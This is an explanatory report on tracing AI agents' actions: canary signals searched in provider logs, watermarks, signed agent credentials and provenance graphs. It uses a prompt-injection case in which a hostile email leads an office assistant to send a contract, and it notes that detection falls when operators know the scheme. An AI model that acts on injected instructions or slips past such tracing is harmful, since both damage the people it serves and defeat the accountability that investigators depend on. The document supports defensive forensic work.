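Some codes are lost even when the operator is honest. A telephone agent may mishear the number, and a browsing agent may lose the code by summarising a page before passing it to the model. When a language model condensed the test pages, the most durable visible codes still survived more than 60% of the time.

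The alternative is a signal based on meaning, such as a caller's mood, the way a message frames its subject or the layout of a web page. These properties can survive summarization or transcription. The provider detects them with a classifier or probe, much as it already screens for misuse.

A single property of this kind does not identify anyone, because many sessions share it. In a test with hacking agents, the detector found an average of 6.3 of its 28 properties in sessions where nobody had placed any. Investigators therefore choose a set of *k* properties at random from a longer list and keep it secret from the operator. The provider reports a session if it contains at least *m* of the *k* properties. The list for conversations had 30 properties, which allows 142,506 sets of five.

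Setting *m* below *k* lets a session match even if the classifier misses a property or the agent's software removes one. A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but misses more of the sessions investigators are looking for.

### How accurate is the search?

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based signals on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises in which an agent had to find hidden text on a vulnerable website. The table shows results when the operator did not try to avoid the search. The last column multiplies each false-positive rate by 10,000, an invented number of innocent sessions active in one time window.

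| Test | Signals that had to match | Marked items found | False-positive rate | False matches in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

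With five signals, the matches would usually include the right session, along with hundreds of innocent ones. The strictest settings in the table cut the false matches to about 20 but miss more than a fifth of the marked items. Either way, investigators can treat a match as a lead, but they need other evidence before they accuse anyone. Recovery also falls when the operator knows the scheme, and it falls steeply in conversations.

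The error rates on real traffic could be quite different. A small language model wrote all the test conversations, and the researchers did not search any provider's logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have done better partly because it had more text to examine. The hacking test had only 150 unmarked sessions, so its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 8%.

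Exact text looks more useful for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators don't always have to plant it, because any passage works if it is long enough and appears in no other session in the time window. Hugging Face might have found such a passage in what its servers sent to the intruders. OpenAI might have recognised its agents days earlier if there had been a standard way to send the passage to the main providers, and if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

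A correct match still identifies only an account. That account may belong to someone whose key was stolen, or to an honest company whose assistant was hijacked. Chocron and colleagues recognise that an outside attacker is the immediate cause of the harm in a hijacking, but investigators would have to find that attacker by other means.

### Why watermarks and fingerprints identify only the model

Watermarks and fingerprints are older ways of tracing AI output. A common type of watermark splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list each time the model chooses a word, and makes green words slightly more likely. A long passage with far more green words than chance would produce probably came from a model with that watermark, though a single green word is not enough evidence. Rewording the passage weakens the signal, but watermarks that work at the level of meaning survive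 rewording better.

A fingerprint identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, or from a signal its developers built into it. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that work similarly, inferring an attacker's model from its replies.

Watermarks and fingerprints don't normally identify an account, because thousands of customers use the same model and their text all carries the same mark. Chocron and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that these signals come out of the model. Only the provider can connect a session to an account, and to do so it needs something it can look up in its own records. A canary provides this because it goes into the model as input, which the provider logs.

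A provider could in principle give every customer a different watermark. This might help trace a long fraudulent email, but an intrusion mostly leaves commands and network requests, which may contain too little text to detect the watermark reliably. Fingerprints can still save time by suggesting which provider to ask first. They help less with an open-weight model, because many companies may host it.

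### Credentials for agents

Many assistants use the employee's own token, so the mail log records the employee as the sender even when someone else gave the instruction. If the agent had its own credential, the log could show that the agent sent the message. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that any service an agent contacts should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for what it is trying to do.

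Digital signatures make it possible to trace an agent's actions. Suppose an employee wants an assistant to read mail and write drafts until Friday. The employee's software writes this permission down and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the employee's side holds. The assistant shows the signed permission to the mail service, which checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the permission, the check fails. The mail service can then record the agent, the employee and the permission together.

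Agents also hand work to other agents, so a service may need to check a whole chain of permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that bind each agent to its owner and leave a trail back to a person. In some designs covered by *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a separate program keeps the key to a service, checks the agent's permission and carries out the request. A hijacked agent then has no key to leak, although it can still misuse any permission it has.

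In the contract example, a signed permission to send mail would still not show whether the employee wanted this contract sent to this address.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the transaction's contents and the system returns a receipt. If office email worked like this, no mandate would have matched the stolen contract, and the mail service could have refused to send it.

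But people send far more emails than payments, and would soon tire of signing for each one. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that users who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. Their approval is then much weaker evidence of what they intended. Anthropic's testers similarly rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Better credentials could also make stolen keys less useful. NIST recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a separate secret key so that a thief who finds only the token can't use it. The activist who ran a month-long campaign using keys found in public software would have found it harder if those keys had required a second secret.

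Signed permissions mainly help trace honest operators' agents. A criminal has no reason to give an agent a credential with a real name on it. Services could refuse agents that lack such a credential, but they would first have to recognise that they are dealing with an agent. NIST notes that a business may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a person, especially if the consumer has given the agent a password.

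### What was available in 2026?

Companies can already build part of this with OAuth and with SPIFFE, a standard that gives a piece of software its own cryptographic identity. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is working on extensions. One of them, Transaction Tokens, would carry information about the original permission through a chain of people, agents and services, so that each link could receive less authority than the one before. Another project, WIMSE, covers the identity of software that works across several systems, but NIST still described it as emerging in August.

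NIST's own project was at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how companies could connect an agent's actions to a person's approval. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "soliciting comments". The centre now uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI.

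Booth and colleagues also limit the project at first to the easier case of agents inside businesses, where the owner has some control over them. They leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The first results may therefore help a company investigate its own assistant but do little for people targeted by an assistant that belongs to someone else.

Commercial products are further along. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in a company's sign-in system, became generally available in April, according to a copy of the release note in *General Availability* (2026). Microsoft requires every agent to have a human sponsor. When a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, the system can transfer the agent to someone else so it doesn't keep running with nobody in charge. Administrators can also block agents that look risky.

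Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring* explains that administrators can filter the sign-in log to show only agents. An investigator could then quickly see that an assistant had signed in, if it used its own identity instead of the employee's. The investigator would need to interpret the name of the agent's sponsor more carefully, because the sponsor may be a manager who has never instructed the agent.

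Entra Agent ID comes with Agent 365, which Microsoft listed at $15 per user per month in April. That would be $180,000 a year for a company with 1,000 users, although the price also covers other tools for managing agents.

### Linking an action to the text that prompted it

Provenance records connect each action to the information that led to it. The company needs them to find out which of the week's emails led the assistant to send the contract, because even a perfect identity system could not show that.

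In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works related to this problem. They point out that an ordinary log may show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. They propose recording an agent's work as a graph, a network of items (such as emails, tool results and saved memories) and events (such as tool calls) joined by labelled links.

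The graph has nine types of link in four groups. Suppose the hostile instruction in the contract example was in the 37th message the assistant read.

| Group | Example | How an investigator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The assistant read message 37 and later called the mail tool | Read the ordinary log |
| Derivation | The recipient's address came from message 37 | Trace the address back through the tool call to the message |
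| Cause | Without message 37, the assistant would not have sent the contract | Run the task again without the message, or track its influence |
| Support | The employee's request justified sending the contract | Compare the request with the action; in this case, it did not |

The difference between causing an action and authorizing it matters when deciding who was responsible. Message 37 caused the assistant to send the contract but gave it no authority to do so. A log that listed the message only as the action's "source" would not show whether the message caused the action, authorized it, or both.

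Why an agent acted is also harder to record than what it did. The log can show that the assistant had 60 emails in its input when it acted, but any of them could have influenced it. An investigator could repeat the task with and without message 37, running each version many times because agents don't always behave the same way. If the assistant sent the contract in 18 of 20 runs with the message and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the message caused the action. The company would need to have kept the other emails, the instructions and the same version of the model, and to run the test where the assistant could not really send anything.

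Wang and colleagues conclude that a company with a limited budget should log each step and invest in the ability to replay tasks. Recording every word the model processes would cost more and still not show what caused the agent's actions. They also treat the agent's own explanation of its reasons as the weakest kind of link.

Some systems track influence while the agent is working. Fides labels information by how trusted and how confidential it is, then enforces rules based on those labels. Agent-Sentry tracks where the values in sensitive tool calls came from. A company could use such a system to stop an assistant from sending a document to an address found in a stranger's email. That rule would also block some honest requests, such as a new client's request to send a contract to a colleague.

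An agent's saved memories also need a provenance record. Chen and colleagues explain that text can be harmless when an agent reads it once but dangerous after the agent saves it or turns it into a rule for later work. If a company discovers a hostile email months later, deleting it will not remove the copies and summaries the agent made. A provenance record could help the company find them, but Chen and colleagues found little research on whether this kind of repair works.

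The records may not be trustworthy, because a company that faces blame for a leak has a reason to alter its logs, and an intruder may alter them too. One known safeguard is to include in every log entry a hash of the previous one, so that if an entry is changed later, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Wang and colleagues found no report of such tamper-evident records in the agent systems they reviewed. They also found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action. Their selection was not exhaustive, so other systems may keep tamper-evident records.

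### Could tracing implicate the wrong person?

A false match in a canary search could expose an innocent customer to an investigation or a ban. Chocron and colleagues want the provider's abuse team or a legal process to review every match before anyone acts on it. They also say the threshold should depend on the consequences of a mistake. A provider might accept a fairly loose match before warning a customer about a faulty agent, but it should require much stronger evidence before giving a name to the police.

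The protocol also requires the provider to keep each request secret from the operator. This prevents a criminal from learning of the search, but an innocent customer cannot object until later. The protocol does require a record of every request, which would at least let an outside reviewer check how often searches led to the wrong account.

A different danger with signed permissions is that they can be mistaken for proof of intent. They are partly meant to provide what security engineers call "non-repudiation", meaning that people cannot later deny what they authorised, but a valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key. A thief may have stolen the key, or the employee may have approved a vague request that the assistant then misread. An employer who made this mistake could punish an employee for something a stranger's email had caused.

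### Who else could use these tools?

A government could use the canary protocol for political surveillance. It could place a signal on a web page about a banned political movement, then ask providers which accounts had an assistant that read the page. The same method would work with a signal in an email to a journalist. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep a record of them for audit. These safeguards depend on who authorises those bodies, and some governments would consider the political search legitimate.

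The protocol protects privacy in some ways. The provider runs the search itself, so the body that requests it doesn't see unrelated conversations. Ordinary users don't have to register their agents or give their names to every website. But the provider still has to scan every session in the time window, and to use meaning-based signals, it has to classify the tone and subject of innocent people's conversations.

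Making agents traceable could reduce people's privacy. If an assistant's credentials included the same personal identifier everywhere, shops and websites could combine their records of what its owner read and bought. A company's provenance records would contain much of its employees' mail. Wang and colleagues list privacy among the drawbacks of more detailed records, along with storage and the work of labelling them.

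### Cooperation and self-hosted models

The canary protocol works only if the right provider takes part and has kept its logs. Investigators may not know at first which provider that is, so they may have to ask many. The attacker who targeted online retailers used Claude and two Chinese models, so one case could involve companies under different governments. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider has nothing to search later. When a reseller sends many people's requests through one account, the search finds the reseller, and investigators then need the reseller's cooperation too.

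Providers would also have to pay for the searches. Searching for exact text is cheap, and Chocron and colleagues found that search time rose in proportion to the number of documents, up to the 13,000 they tested. Meaning-based signals need trained classifiers and temporary storage for the data they read. Providers that already run probes for safety could reuse some of that equipment, but they would still need staff to check the matches.

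When an operator runs a model on private machines, no provider has a log, so the protocol does not apply. An honest company can still trace an agent it runs this way through its own credentials and provenance records, and may find this easier because it controls the whole system. If a criminal keeps no records, investigators have to rely on the evidence they would use against any other intruder, such as rented servers, payments, reused aliases and seized computers.
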